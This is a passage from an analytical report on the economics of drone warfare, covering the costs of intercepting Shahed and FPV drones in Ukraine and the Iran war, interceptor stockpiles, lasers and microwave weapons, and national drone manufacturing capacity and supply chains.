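Suppose a $4 million Patriot missile has a 90 per cent chance of stopping a Shahed that would otherwise have an 80 per cent chance of hitting its target. Firing the missile makes sense if a hit would cause more than $5.6 million of damage. If the target is a power station that would lose $100 million of equipment, the missile prevents $72 million of expected damage, so the defender should fire even though the missile costs 89 times as much as the drone.

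When missiles are scarce, the time it takes to replace a Patriot matters much more than its price in the budget. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the defender will run out, and that a ballistic missile will then do $200 million of damage that this Patriot could have prevented. Firing it at a drone now effectively costs about $45 million, and makes sense only to protect something worth more than $60 million.

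A rich country can also afford to spend more on stopping drones than its enemy spends on launching them, and can do so for a long time. The United States has a far larger defence budget than Iran, so it could outlast Iran financially even if it spent more in every exchange, but it can only fire missiles that factories have already built.

### Russia's raids on Ukraine

Ukraine has dealt with these costs the longest. It first used high-end systems such as the Patriot against Shaheds, according to an analyst quoted by Middle East Eye, but the missiles were too expensive and scarce to keep doing so. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* counts about 600 Patriot missiles delivered to Ukraine since the war began. At one missile per drone, they would have lasted less than four days against the raids of December 2025. Ukraine switched to jamming, Gepard anti-aircraft guns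 designed during the Cold War, and machine guns mounted on transport planes, and later added interceptor drones.

Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, counts 54,538 launches in 2025, including decoys. Ukraine stopped 47,275 of them, or 87 per cent, and Anokhin records the other 7,263 as hits. These two figures add up to the total, so the table has no separate category for drones that crashed on their own or landed in a field. Some recorded hits may therefore have struck nothing useful, and mechanical failures may have been counted as interceptions.

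For 2026, *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026) gives totals for Russia's night raids in November, and *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) separates the new jet-powered drones from the rest.

| Period | Launched | Share stopped | Not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| January and February 2025 | 6,533 | 97% | 192 |
| October 2025 | 5,298 | 81% | 989 |
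| December 2025 | 5,131 | 83% | 886 |
| September 2026, jet-powered only | 2,730 | 55% | about 1,230 |
| November 2026, night raids | 6,421 | 82% | 1,137 |
| One week in late November 2026, jet-powered | about 1,130 | 77% | 255 |
| The same week, other drones | about 780 | 91% | about 70 |

The launch figures for the last two rows are calculated from the percentages. They are consistent with the Ukrainian General Staff's total of just over 1,900 launches and almost 1,600 interceptions, which UNN's *Генштаб сообщил, сколько российских воздушных целей удалось сбить над Украиной* (2026) reports. All these interception figures rely on Ukrainian official data, and a government has reasons to report a high success rate.

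Anokhin gives several reasons why more drones got through as 2025 went on. Russia fitted antennas that resist jamming, and added cameras and modems so operators could steer around defences. It also attacked more places near the front or the border, where the flight is short.

Mass raids had the lowest hit rates. On the night of 26 December 2025, Russia launched 519 drones and Ukraine recorded only 25 hits, or 5 per cent. On some days with 100 to 200 drones, 40 to 50 per cent got through. This seems to contradict Hughes's salvo equation, which predicts that a bigger attack is more likely to overwhelm the defence. But mass raids also contained a larger share of decoys and flew deep into the country, and Russia combined them with missiles. If 500 drones kept the defenders busy while a few ballistic missiles destroyed a power station, the raid may have succeeded even though hardly any drones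 hit.

In the spring of 2026 the defence seemed to be winning. Russian launches reached 6,583 in April, then a record, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine*. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that interceptor drones flew nearly 55 per cent more missions in March than in February and had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones by May. Russian activity then fell noticeably.

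Russia responded with jet-powered drones, which are too fast for many existing interceptors. It launched about 350 in June, 1,500 in July and 2,730 in September, when Ukraine stopped only 55 per cent of them. On 6 December, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said Ukraine could now stop at least 80 per cent of the jets and 95 to 100 per cent of ordinary Shaheds, depending on the weather (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). The Shahed figure is slightly higher than the 91 per cent in the General Staff's data for late November.

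Much of the recovery depends on an expensive weapon, the F-16 fighter. Drapatyi said F-16s shoot down 40 per cent of the jet-powered drones, and that Ukraine is short of air-to-air missiles for them. At November's rate of launches, F-16s would shoot down roughly 900 to 1,100 of these drones a month. Air-to-air missiles typically cost several hundred thousand dollars each, so unless the pilots mostly use guns or cheaper rockets, the cost-exchange ratio against jet-powered drones is probably well above 1.

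Ukraine stopped almost the same share of drones in November 2026 as in December 2025, after a year in which both sides introduced new machines. But the United Nations counted 95 per cent more civilian deaths in October 2026 than in October 2025. Fenbert links the increase to both the jets and Russia's ballistic missiles.

Whether the raids pay for Russia depends on the cost of each drone that gets through:

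cost per hit = price of a drone ÷ share not stopped

At $50,000 per drone, a hit costs $250,000 when the defence stops 80 per cent, $500,000 at 90 per cent, $1 million at 95 per cent and $5 million at 99 per cent. The last few percentage points therefore add most to the attacker's cost. Counting decoys at $10,000 each, Russia's average cost per hit in 2025 was about $250,000. That is very cheap for damaging a power station but expensive for damaging a house. Attacking a large transformer would still be rational even if the defence stopped 95 per cent of drones, as Ukraine does with ordinary Shaheds.

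Russia has the same problem with Ukrainian drones. Its defence ministry said Russia destroyed 15,848 of them in November 2026, about two and a half times as many as Russia launched in its night raids, although the ministry's count may include more kinds of drone. The ministry gave no number for those that got through.

### Patriots in the Iran war

The war that began with American and Israeli strikes on Iran in early 2026 shows how drones can run down stocks of expensive interceptors. Iran sent about 2,150 drones at the Gulf states between 1 and 8 March, by CSIS's figures. At $50,000 each, they cost about $108 million. Stopping each one with a single Patriot missile would have cost $8.6 billion. The United States had only 2,330 of the latest Patriot missiles before the war, according to a CSIS estimate reproduced in Small Wars Journal.

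The defenders did not do this. The United Arab Emirates, Iran's main target, also used fighter jets and Apache helicopters against drones, as the Elrom Center describes. By 3 March it had intercepted 755 of 812 drones, or 93 per cent, and 172 of 186 ballistic missiles, according to defence ministry figures in PIR Center's *In the skies over the Gulf* (2026). The Emirates soon began publishing less, according to Breaking Defense's *UAE fights off outsized share of Iranian attacks* (2026), so later rates are harder to judge. Because the sky was crowded, Kuwaiti air defences also mistook three American F-15E fighters for hostile aircraft and shot them down, a loss that cost-exchange ratios do not include.

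American stocks still fell quickly. The United States fired between 1,060 and 1,430 Patriots in the first 39 days, which led to the widely repeated claim that it used about half its stock. Fortune (2026) reported in April that the military had also used half its interceptors for THAAD, a separate missile-defence system. Fighting resumed in the summer, and Army Times (2026) put the share of Patriots used at about 65 per cent by late July. Korte gives 759 to 827 missiles remaining. The United States has now used closer to two-thirds of its Patriots than half, or about 1,500 missiles worth almost $6 billion.

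Urbanski's commentary for RUSI is misleading in using these losses as evidence for cheap drones. He says that swarms of drones costing a few thousand dollars each forced the Americans to spend interceptors costing millions. A Shahed costs about ten times what he says, and both Korte and Army Times report that the Americans used Patriots mainly against ballistic missiles. Iran fired around 880 missiles of all types in the first week of March alone, which could explain a large part of the losses. Defenders probably fired some Patriots at drones, since CSIS says the drone raids forced them to use costly interceptors, but none of these analyses gives the number.

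The episode is better evidence that factories matter. Lockheed Martin was building about 650 Patriot missiles a year, and half went to other countries. At that rate the United States would need more than four and a half years to replace 1,500. It has signed a contract worth up to $58.6 billion to expand production through 2032, but Park's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* concludes that the problem is now time rather than money. It estimates that the 3,203 missiles in the next budget will not start arriving until May 2029.

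The interceptor shortage may already have affected a decision about the war. According to Small Wars Journal's *The Munitions Reckoning* (2026), *The New York Times* reported in July that Trump had shelved plans to escalate, partly because stocks were low. Mike Waltz, the American ambassador to the United Nations, insisted that the military had everything it needed. CSIS thought stocks were sufficient for any plausible fight with Iran and worried more about a war with China. In *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, Park judges that Iran's attacks caused casualties and extensive damage to bases but did not reduce American and allied operations.

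### Lasers and microwave weapons

A laser shot is cheap because it uses only electricity. Britain's defence ministry puts a shot from its DragonFire laser at about £10. But the laser itself is expensive, so the cost per drone depends on how many drones it stops before it breaks or the enemy destroys it.

Range is a more serious limit than price for the laser that Azhnyuk compared with 6,000 FPV drones. The laser may reach only two kilometres, and it needs three seconds to stop each drone, starting again if the drone dodges. An FPV drone flying at 30 metres a second crosses that distance in 67 seconds, so one laser can stop about 22 drones that arrive together. Stopping 600 would take 27 or 28 lasers costing over $80 million, while the drones cost $300,000. The lasers would have to defeat about 270 such attacks before the drones they destroyed were worth as much as the lasers.

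Lasers are much more cost-effective against Shaheds. At 50 metres a second, a Shahed spends 40 seconds in range, so each laser can stop 13, and stopping a group of 600 would take 46 lasers costing $138 million. The 600 Shaheds would cost $30 million, so after five raids the attacker would have lost drones worth more than the lasers. This assumes that three seconds is also enough to stop a Shahed, which is much bigger than an FPV drone, and that the Shaheds fly within range of the lasers. Covering the whole of Ukraine with two-kilometre circles would take about 48,000 lasers. Lasers are therefore better suited to defending single sites, such as a power station or an air base, and even there they would have much less time to stop a jet-powered drone.

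In *Factories First*, Feldmann and Keselman (2025) calculate that defending ten kilometres of front against a million drones would take about 278 one-megawatt lasers, each destroying one drone per second. These lasers would draw some 800 megawatts, nearly the output of a large nuclear reactor. They conclude that only an equally cheap swarm can stop a cheap swarm.

They do not state how long the battle lasts, but their number implies it:

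1,000,000 drones ÷ 278 drones per second ≈ 3,600 seconds

The lasers have to destroy all million drones in about an hour, which is a reasonable guess because FPV drones cannot fly for long. The defenders would need 12 lasers if the drones arrived evenly over a day, and 1,667 if they arrived in ten minutes. The size of the attack is far less plausible than the timing. A million drones is a quarter of Ukraine's FPV drone output in 2025, and comes to 100 drones for every metre of this front. If each two-person team launched one drone every ten minutes, launching them all within the hour would take 333,000 people.

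The comparison with a reactor also depends on assuming a one-megawatt laser. Azhnyuk's laser has a hundredth of that power and takes three times as long per drone. About 830 such lasers could do the same work with 24 megawatts of electricity, if the drones all came within range and none dodged. The lasers would cost $2.5 billion, while the drones would cost $500 million. Even the full 800 megawatts for an hour would cost only about $80,000 at $100 per megawatt-hour. The main difficulty is getting hundreds of lasers and their power supply to the right ten kilometres of front and protecting them there.

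Microwave weapons could lower the cost of stopping drones more than lasers, because a single pulse can disable the electronics of many drones at once. In an American demonstration in August 2025, the company Epirus brought down 49 drones with one pulse. A laser takes ten times as long to stop ten times as many drones, but stopping a tight group of 50 with microwaves costs hardly more than stopping one. Attackers could spread their drones out, but they would then lose some of the benefit of having them arrive together. A company demonstration is also weak evidence of how well the weapon would work against shielded drones or under shelling.

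By late 2026, neither kind of weapon had stopped many drones relative to the size of the raids. Israel's defence ministry said in 2025 that prototype lasers had shot down dozens of drones in the previous year's fighting, but Russia launches dozens on even its quietest nights. According to published accounts, Ukraine stops drones with interceptor drones, aircraft, guns, missiles and jamming.

### A contest in interceptors

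Interceptor drones have the strongest record of the cheap defences, but they also depend on manufacturing capacity. Ukraine said it produced over 100,000 of them in 2025 and was delivering about 950 a day that December, when Russia was launching 166 drones a day. That is nearly six interceptors for every incoming drone, although a 60 per cent success rate implies that Ukraine needed fewer than two on average.

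Some of the extra interceptors probably went into storage, but a defender needs a surplus because the attacker chooses where to strike. Suppose Russia can send 500 Shaheds at any one of 20 cities. Stopping them all would take about 830 interceptors, and each city needs its own stock because interceptors have a short range. The 20 stocks would cost $50 million, twice as much as the raid. If the attacker keeps using the same drones, the defender then has to replace only the 830 interceptors it used, for $2.5 million, while another raid would cost the attacker $25 million.

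Daily spending in Ukraine was between these extremes. At $3,000 each, 950 interceptors a day cost about $2.9 million, roughly half of what Russia was spending on drones and decoys if the prices above are right. A ratio of 0.5 still favors the defender, but it is five times the table's ratio for a single interceptor and excludes the cost of radars and crews.

The number of crews also limits defenders. If an interceptor flight takes ten minutes, one crew can make six in an hour, so a city facing 500 Shaheds within an hour needs about 140 crews, and protecting 20 cities this way takes 2,800. Most of these crews would be idle on any given night. Autonomy would therefore help defenders at least as much as attackers, and CSIS recommends software that lets interceptors recognise targets and work in groups.

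When defence is cheap, the production contest mostly shifts to interceptors. Defenders need more of them as the number of attacking drones rises, as they did in Clark and colleagues' swarm simulations. But the contest becomes less one-sided, because a country that can stop a $50,000 drone for $5,000 doesn't need to match its enemy's spending. Premise 4 is right that drones still get through in damaging numbers, but a poorer defender can limit them more than it implies.

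The jet-powered drones show how a defender can lose that advantage. Ukraine had learned to stop ordinary Shaheds and was making hundreds of interceptors a day, but *A war of drones* blames Ukraine's leaders for failing to foresee the jets. Even a large stock of cheap interceptors is of little use if they are too slow. Ukraine now has to finish developing faster ones and mass-produce them, and until it does, it depends on fighter pilots and scarce missiles.

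## What drone manufacturing capacity consists of and who has it

Premise 5 is that drone numbers depend on manufacturing capacity, which is unequal and slow to change. Published figures are hard to compare because officials and journalists use "production" to mean orders, stock or capacity as well as actual output. An order is a promise to buy, and stock is what an army has left after using some of the output. Capacity figures are partly forecasts because they include drones that nobody has built yet.

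An announcement by Ukraine's defence ministry in October 2026 led to this kind of confusion. Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, reports that the ministry's purchasing agency ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and received almost 3.7 times as many. These figures measure orders and deliveries, not production, and 3.7 times as many is an increase of 270 per cent, not 370. For FPV drones alone, according to the ministry, contracts were 54 per cent above the total for 2025, while deliveries had grown almost 3.7 times. Deliveries probably grew faster than contracts because many drones ordered in 2025 arrived in 2026, though the ministry may also have compared different months.

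### What the Pentagon has ordered and received

The gap between orders and deliveries is easiest to see in the United States, because the Pentagon publishes both. Its Drone Dominance Program buys small attack drones through competitions called Gauntlets, in which soldiers test companies' drones and the makers of the best ones win orders. The first Gauntlet ended in March 2026.

Urbanski reports in a RUSI commentary that the Pentagon had ordered 22,320 of these drones and received fewer than 3,000 by mid-2026. That agrees with the June count in Breaking Defense (2026), by which one company, Neros, had shipped 2,400 drones and all the others combined had shipped 560. The military had formally accepted only 1,040 of them.

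Deliveries then sped up, reaching 13,440 drones, or 60 per cent of the order, by 25 August (Roblin 2026, *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*). The Pentagon had wanted half the drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. Only three of the eleven companies had finished delivering, and inspectors had not yet accepted any of the 2,000 drones from one of those three.

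The increase since June works out to between 40,000 and 60,000 drones a year. If Ukraine builds 8.5 million FPV drones a year, it makes 13,440 in about 14 hours.

The programme is supposed to grow quickly. In September, Harper's *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of the second Gauntlet, and more than 200,000 over the whole programme by 2027. Two more main rounds are due at roughly six-month intervals. According to Reuters' *Pentagon says US industry still years from matching Ukraine’s wartime output* (2026), the programme will have ordered just under 200,000 drones by February 2027. Travis Metz, who runs the programme, argued that reaching 200,000 from zero is much harder than expanding from there.

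Price is another obstacle. The programme's $1.1 billion budget for 200,000 drones works out to $5,500 each. The U.S. Department of War hopes to cut the unit price from $5,000 to about $3,000, which would still be six times Azhnyuk's $500.

The United States also makes larger drones, but announced totals can mix drones with other equipment. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) describes a $782 million delivery to American forces in the Middle East. About 1,300 of the items were one-way attack drones and more than 24,000 were counter-drone systems, a category that can include jammers and sensors as well as interceptor drones.

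### Ukrainian and Russian output

Estimates of Ukraine's drone output for 2026 range from 5 million to 10 million. In July, *Ukraine will build 5M drones in 2026. NATO must learn how* (Novelly, 2026) quoted the lowest estimate, more than 5 million, from Air Chief Marshal Johnny Stringer, a NATO deputy commander. Metz estimated 6 million to 7 million that month, counting only small FPV attack drones. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* reported a government plan for 7 million military drones.

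The highest figure comes from President Volodymyr Zelensky. In June he said Ukraine should make about 10 million drones during the year and could double that, according to *Цьогоріч Україна виготовить близько 10 млн дронів, але можемо подвоїти цю кількість* (Костенко, 2026). A month later he said Ukraine already produced 10 million a year, according to *Zelensky Says Ukraine Plans to Double Drone Production to 20M Per Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026).

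Both versions could be true of a growing industry. If Ukraine's monthly output rose steadily from 500,000 drones in January to a million in December, it would make 9 million over the year, but its December output would equal 12 million a year.

The latest and most useful estimate comes from Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament. In RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* (2026), published in late November, he puts this year's output at 8 to 9 million FPV drones. That excludes bombers, fixed-wing drones and interceptors, so a total of about 10 million is believable. Firsov is not an official source, but his estimate fits both Zelensky's total and the ministry's sharp rise in deliveries. Stringer's figure is best read as a cautious minimum.

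Firsov's estimate makes Smith's figure of 60,000 FPV drones used per day look even less likely as an average. Eight to nine million a year is 22,000 to 25,000 a day, close to the 25,000 that Axe reports. Even the 20 million a year that Zelensky hopes to reach with foreign money would not sustain Smith's figure. An army could briefly use 60,000 a day by drawing on stock, since a reserve of a million drones would cover the extra 35,000 a day for about four weeks. Another possibility is that Smith's figure counts flights, so a reconnaissance drone that flies ten times a day would count ten times.

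Most of the numbers for Russia come from Ukrainian intelligence. Romanenko (2026), in *Russia deploying additional forces to counter Ukrainian UAVs*, reports a Russian plan for 7.3 million FPV drones and 7.8 million warheads for various drones in 2026. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia plans millions of FPV drones this year* (2026) says the FPV drone figure is 3 million higher than the previous year's, which implies that Russia made a little over 4 million in 2025.

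Ukrainian News' *Russia sharply increases drone production*, citing Bloomberg and Russian state statistics, reports that Russian drone production in April 2026 was 117 per cent higher than a year earlier. Sputnik's *Supply of Drones to Russian Army More Than Doubled Compared to 2025* (2026) reports a similar claim by a deputy defence minister. Doubling the 2025 figure gives about 8.6 million. But if Ukraine makes 1.5 times as many FPV drones as Russia, as Syrskyi's mid-year comparison suggests, Russia makes only about 5.7 million. The planned 7.3 million is between these figures, so Russia may be roughly on schedule.

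Russia is much further ahead in long-range drones. *Russia Could Soon Produce 500 Shahed and Jet Drones Daily* (Litnarovych) reports that Russia plans to build 110,000 in 2026, about 60,000 of them strike drones. *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (Katola, 2026) reports an order of more than 100,000, and *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes* (NV, 2026) puts output at 10,000 a month. But Russia launched only 6,421 drones in its night raids in November. The rest may be in storage or used for other jobs, or Ukrainian intelligence may have overestimated output.

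The table puts the main figures together. China's army does not publish its drone output, so the Chinese rows cover only its civilian industry.

| Country and type | Number | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, all types | At least 4 million | Output, 2025 | Euromaidan Press |
| Ukraine, FPV | 8–9 million | Estimated output, 2026 | RBC-Ukraine |
| Ukraine, all types | About 10 million | Plan for 2026, stated in June | Костенко |
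| Ukraine, interceptors | Over 100,000 | Output, 2025 | Ukrainian government |
| Russia, FPV | About 4 million | Implied output, 2025 | RBC-Ukraine |
| Russia, FPV | 7.3 million | Plan for 2026, reported in May | Romanenko |
| Russia, long-range | 10,000 a month | Estimated output, October 2026 | NV |
| US, FPV | 13,440 | Deliveries from the first Gauntlet by 25 August 2026 | Roblin |
| US, long-range attack | Over 1,300 | Deliveries to the Middle East in 2026, by November | Newsroom America |
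| China, civilian drones | 76% of the world market | Share of one company, DJI | *Unmanned Aerial Systems* |
| China, armed drones | 1 billion a year | Estimated capacity within a year, July 2025 | Feldmann and Keselman |

The first American row covers only one programme. For the whole United States, Euromaidan Press cites a Bloomberg figure of 100,000 combat drones a year, about one per cent of Ukraine's total. The DJI figure comes from the chapter *Unmanned Aerial Systems* in *The Arsenal of Democracy*, a book about American military industry.

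### The parts and who makes them

Ukraine made 800,000 drones in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025. If it makes about 10 million this year, it will have increased output more than tenfold in three years, while under bombardment. Final assembly capacity can therefore grow quickly, at least for small drones. The capacity to make some of the parts is much slower to change.

**Motors and magnets.** A quadcopter has four electric motors, each of which needs strong permanent magnets made from rare earths, a group of metals that China dominates. Urbanski puts China's share of these magnets at 90 to 98 per cent. Feldmann and Keselman think that, given enough investment and a firm promise of orders, American industry could set up an entirely domestic line within 12 months and make motors for about $30 each. Thirteen months later, Roblin still listed motors among the parts in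 short supply. But the government had not offered anything like the $25–30 billion Feldmann and Keselman recommended, so the shortage is not a fair test of their timetable.

Today's drones contain little magnet material. If each drone has four motors with ten grams in each, Ukraine's 8.5 million FPV drones would need 340 tonnes a year. If the world makes 250,000 tonnes of these magnets a year and countries other than China make 5 per cent of them, those countries make 12,500 tonnes, more than 30 times what Ukraine needs. Non-Chinese magnet makers could therefore supply a large drone industry if governments gave it priority over car factories, although many of these magnet makers buy their rare earths from China. A billion drones would need 40,000 tonnes, which only China could provide.

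**Batteries.** China also dominates the battery supply chain from raw materials to finished cells. Feldmann and Keselman expected American factories to have 0.8 terawatt-hours of annual battery capacity in 2026. Making 250-watt-hour batteries for ten million drones would use only 0.3 per cent of that. Yet Roblin reports a shortage of batteries for American drones, probably because a factory that makes heavy car batteries can't immediately switch to light ones that release their energy quickly. Long-term contracts could persuade battery companies to build suitable production lines.

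**Circuit boards and chips.** America's share of world circuit-board production has fallen from 30 per cent to about 4 per cent. Feldmann and Keselman consider boards a harder problem than batteries, though they think the remaining American producers could expand quickly if they had several years of orders. The simple chips that control motors are cheap and plentiful, at least in China. Drones that recognise targets need more powerful computers, such as the Nvidia modules found in the wreckage from Zaporizhzhia. *Unmanned Aerial Systems* argues that chips will not give the West much of an advantage before about 2030, because China can already make chips that are nearly as good.

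**Cameras.** Chinese suppliers sell basic camera modules for under $10. Other countries could probably catch up faster in cameras than in other components, because factories that make millions of car cameras could switch some production lines to drone cameras. Thermal cameras for night attacks cost much more and come from fewer, specialised manufacturers.

**Explosives.** Attack drones also need warheads, for which Russia has a separate target of 7.8 million. Military explosives come from a few specialised plants, and new ones take years to build because of the safety rules and the equipment they need. In 2024 the US Army ordered a new TNT plant in Kentucky, the country's first since the 1980s, and did not expect it to open until about 2028. Russia has a strong explosives industry of its own, but not a strong magnet industry.

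**Assembly** is the easiest stage to expand. In Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026), an executive at the British company Skycutter says its Ukrainian partner, SkyFall, makes a drone every 23 seconds and 123,000 a month. That is about 1.5 million a year, roughly a sixth of Ukraine's FPV output. Ukrainian companies generally mould drone bodies from fibreglass, which takes a lot of labour, while DJI injects hot plastic into reusable moulds. These moulds pay for themselves only if a company sells a great many identical drones, which favours countries with a large civilian market.

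Money is probably a tighter limit on Ukrainian assembly than factory space. Another 10 million drones at $500 each would cost $5 billion. Powers reports that Ukraine had about $17 billion of unused EU defence support in October, although it needs that money for other weapons too. Udinmwen (2026), in *More than any other country in the world*, reports Kyiv's claim that Ukraine could make over 30 million drones and robots a year with enough allied funding. That output would also require a supply of more than 100 million motors.

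### How far everyone depends on China

Roblin writes that Ukraine and Russia each build millions of drones a year from cheap Chinese components. Nobody has published a reliable figure for the Chinese share of the parts, but it is evidently so large that neither country could maintain its current output if China stopped selling. Their output figures therefore partly measure how much they can buy from Chinese factories. If capacity includes the ability to produce parts and materials, Ukraine and Russia have much less of it than the table suggests.

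China has already restricted some of these sales. In October 2024 it imposed sanctions on Skydio, the largest American drone maker, which immediately had to ration batteries to its customers. Since April 2025 Chinese exporters have needed a licence to sell several rare earths and the magnets that contain them. This lets officials approve magnets for a car factory and refuse them to a weapons company. Urbanski reports that delayed shipments nearly stopped production at German car suppliers, and that more than 80,000 components in about 1,900 American weapons systems depend directly on minerals that China controls.

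The United States is trying to do without Chinese parts, with mixed results. According to Reuters, the Pentagon's July 2026 rules aim for a completely domestic supply chain, and drones in the second Gauntlet could not contain Chinese motors or batteries. Metz admitted that the vast majority of drones in the first phase probably had Chinese motors. So without Chinese parts, American manufacturers could have built even fewer drones than the small number they delivered.

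Skycutter and SkyFall say they redesigned their drone to remove every Chinese part, and it won the first Gauntlet. So a good drone can be built without Chinese parts, at least in small numbers. But in August the Pentagon was still inspecting all the drones the partnership had delivered. Roblin thinks the reason might be a problem with components or just slow paperwork.

Russia also wants to be less dependent. Politico (2026) obtained internal documents from Rosatom, the state nuclear company, about expanding a carbon-fibre plant in the Alabuga industrial zone in Tatarstan. The plan would add 500 tonnes of fibre a year by 2029. Vivdych (2026), in *Russia's secret drone math*, reports that the extra fibre could raise Russia's output of Shahed-type drones by 78 per cent, or 28,000 a year. But Politico had earlier reported that a Chinese state company supplied the plant with chemicals.

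### Could China make a billion armed drones a year?

Urbanski's figure of nearly a billion drones resembles an estimate published in July 2025 by Feldmann, a manufacturing entrepreneur, and Keselman, who teaches at MIT. They wrote that Chinese civilian manufacturers could switch to armed drones in under a year and make a billion annually without slowing the rest of the economy. They base this on simple comparisons, most of which use American industry, so readers can check them one at a time.

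| Input | Needed for a billion drones | Their comparison | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic | 1 billion pounds | Under 1% of US production | Correct, at 0.8% |
| Batteries | 0.25 terawatt-hours | Under 5% of China's output | Probably too low |
| Assembly | 10 billion parts | About 1% of car assembly | 3.3% for the US, about 1% for China |
| Motors | 4 billion | None | $120 billion at their price of $30 |
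| Whole drones | 1 billion at $500 | None | $500 billion a year |

The battery figure of 250 watt-hours per drone, about as much as four laptop batteries, is sensible because it would keep a drone that uses 500 watts in the air for half an hour. But the total of 0.25 terawatt-hours is under 5 per cent of Chinese output only if China makes more than 5 terawatt-hours of batteries a year. The International Energy Agency put world demand at about one terawatt-hour in 2024. Even after two years of fast growth, the drones would probably need well over 5 per cent of China's output. China could still supply them by making fewer electric cars.

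Their calculation for assembly contains an arithmetic error. They assume ten parts per drone and 30,000 parts per car. America makes about 10 million cars a year, so its car industry assembles 300 billion parts a year. A billion drones would have 10 billion parts, which is 3.3 per cent of that, not the 1 per cent they give. Their figure is about right for China, which builds roughly three times as many cars.

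Ten parts is also a low count for a drone, since four motors and four propellers already make eight, without a battery, camera or radio. Estimating the labour is a better check. If a worker needed half an hour to assemble and test each drone, a billion drones would take 500 million hours, or about 250,000 people working full time for a year. China has well over 100 million people in manufacturing, so assembly would not be the main problem even if the part count were several times too low.

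A cost of $500 billion is about twice China's official defence budget and around 2.5 per cent of its economy. A government fighting a major war could pay that, but it is very hard to believe that China would spend so much on small drones in peacetime, or that it could do so without noticeable effects on the rest of the economy.

Feldmann and Keselman also leave out explosives, among other things. At one kilogram per drone, the warheads would need a million tonnes of explosive a year. That is enough for about 100 million heavy artillery shells, roughly twenty times as many as Russia fires in a year. Explosives may be a bigger obstacle than any of the inputs in the table, and civilian factories can't easily help supply them.

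The estimate is also for cheap piloted drones, but the argument about manufacturing and power depends on autonomous ones. Adding a $200 computer to each drone would cost another $200 billion and require a billion fairly advanced chips. China could use less capable chips, but the drones would probably be worse at finding targets.

Moving and storing the drones would be a large job, but possible. If a shipping container holds 2,500 drones, the army would have to move about 1,100 containers every day. Chinese ports handle many times more than that. Getting the containers across a sea to an island under attack would be far harder, and the army would still need tens of thousands of people to launch the drones.

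Smartphone production is the best evidence for the estimate. Companies sell more than a billion smartphones a year, China assembles most of them, and each contains a battery, cameras, a radio and a far better computer than an ordinary FPV drone has. So Chinese industry can make small electronic devices in these numbers. But it took years to reach that scale, with steady demand and no enemy attacking the factories. Chinese industry is very unlikely to make a billion drones within a year of the order. It might be possible over several years of war, if explosives production could keep up.

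The argument about China doesn't depend on its being able to make a billion drones a year, however. If Feldmann and Keselman's estimate is ten times too high, China could still make 100 million a year, about ten times as many as Ukraine. The estimate would have to be a hundred times too high for China merely to equal Ukraine, which is hard to reconcile with China's position in motors, magnets and batteries. So premise 5 is right that capacity is very unequal, even though the billion figure is probably far too large.

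Their timetable for the United States is less convincing. They thought it could build a million drones a year after 12 months, ten million in the third year and 100 million by the fifth, with $25–30 billion of purchases over five years. But at $500 each, $30 billion would buy 60 million drones, less than one year's output at the final rate. If the United States instead started from 100,000 a year and grew as fast as Ukraine has since 2023 with access to Chinese parts, it would take between five and six years to reach Ukraine's present output.

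### Why old stock loses value

Drones go out of date quickly, so a country with limited manufacturing capacity may struggle to compensate by stockpiling them in peacetime. *Unmanned Aerial Systems* reports that many of the drones America sent to Ukraine became largely ineffective after a few weeks of combat, as the Russians adapted to them. Ukrainian manufacturers change their designs from month to month in response to soldiers' feedback.

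American tests show the same thing, even with no enemy involved. In the first Gauntlet, only 24 per cent of drones flew 10 kilometres. About six months later, all eleven models in the long-distance test reached 15 kilometres. The winners of the first round were presumably better than average, but the Pentagon was still taking delivery of them when clearly better drones appeared.

The effect on a stockpile is easy to calculate. If a country stores *p* drones a month and each loses a fraction *d* of its remaining value every month, then after *n* months the stock is worth

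p × (1 − (1 − d)ⁿ) / d

new drones. The table uses a country that stores a million a month.

| Value lost per month | Worth of 12 million drones stored over one year | Worth of 60 million stored over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.2 million new drones | 19 million |
| 20% | 4.7 million | 5 million |

If drones lose 20 per cent of their value each month, the last four years of the programme add almost nothing to the value of the stock, which can never exceed p/d, or five months of production. This makes it harder for a small producer to win by stockpiling. In the attrition model, a country that built 1,000 drones a day could cancel a rival's threefold advantage in output with an extra 200,000 drones in store, provided the drones destroyed each other at the middle rate. At a 20 per cent monthly loss, its whole stock could never be worth more than about 150,000 new drones.

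Both rates of loss are only illustrations, and the true rate depends largely on whether a software update can fix an old drone. A drone that is too slow may be worth nothing, because software can't fix that. Shaheds have kept their value better than FPV drones because they are used against targets such as power stations, which don't move or change radio frequencies. Drones also probably lose value more slowly in peacetime, when no enemy is studying them every day, but without that test nobody knows which ones would still work.

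A factory that can change its product quickly is worth more than a large warehouse. Big car plants are not ideal for this because, as Urbanski points out, their owners equip them for models that last several years. Changing to a new type of drone can be slow even in wartime. UNITED24 Media's *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000* reports that Russia took about two and a half years to go from testing jet-powered drones to making 3,000 a month. Russia launched 2,730 of them in September, so it was using them nearly as fast as it could build them.

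### Factories can be bombed or cut off

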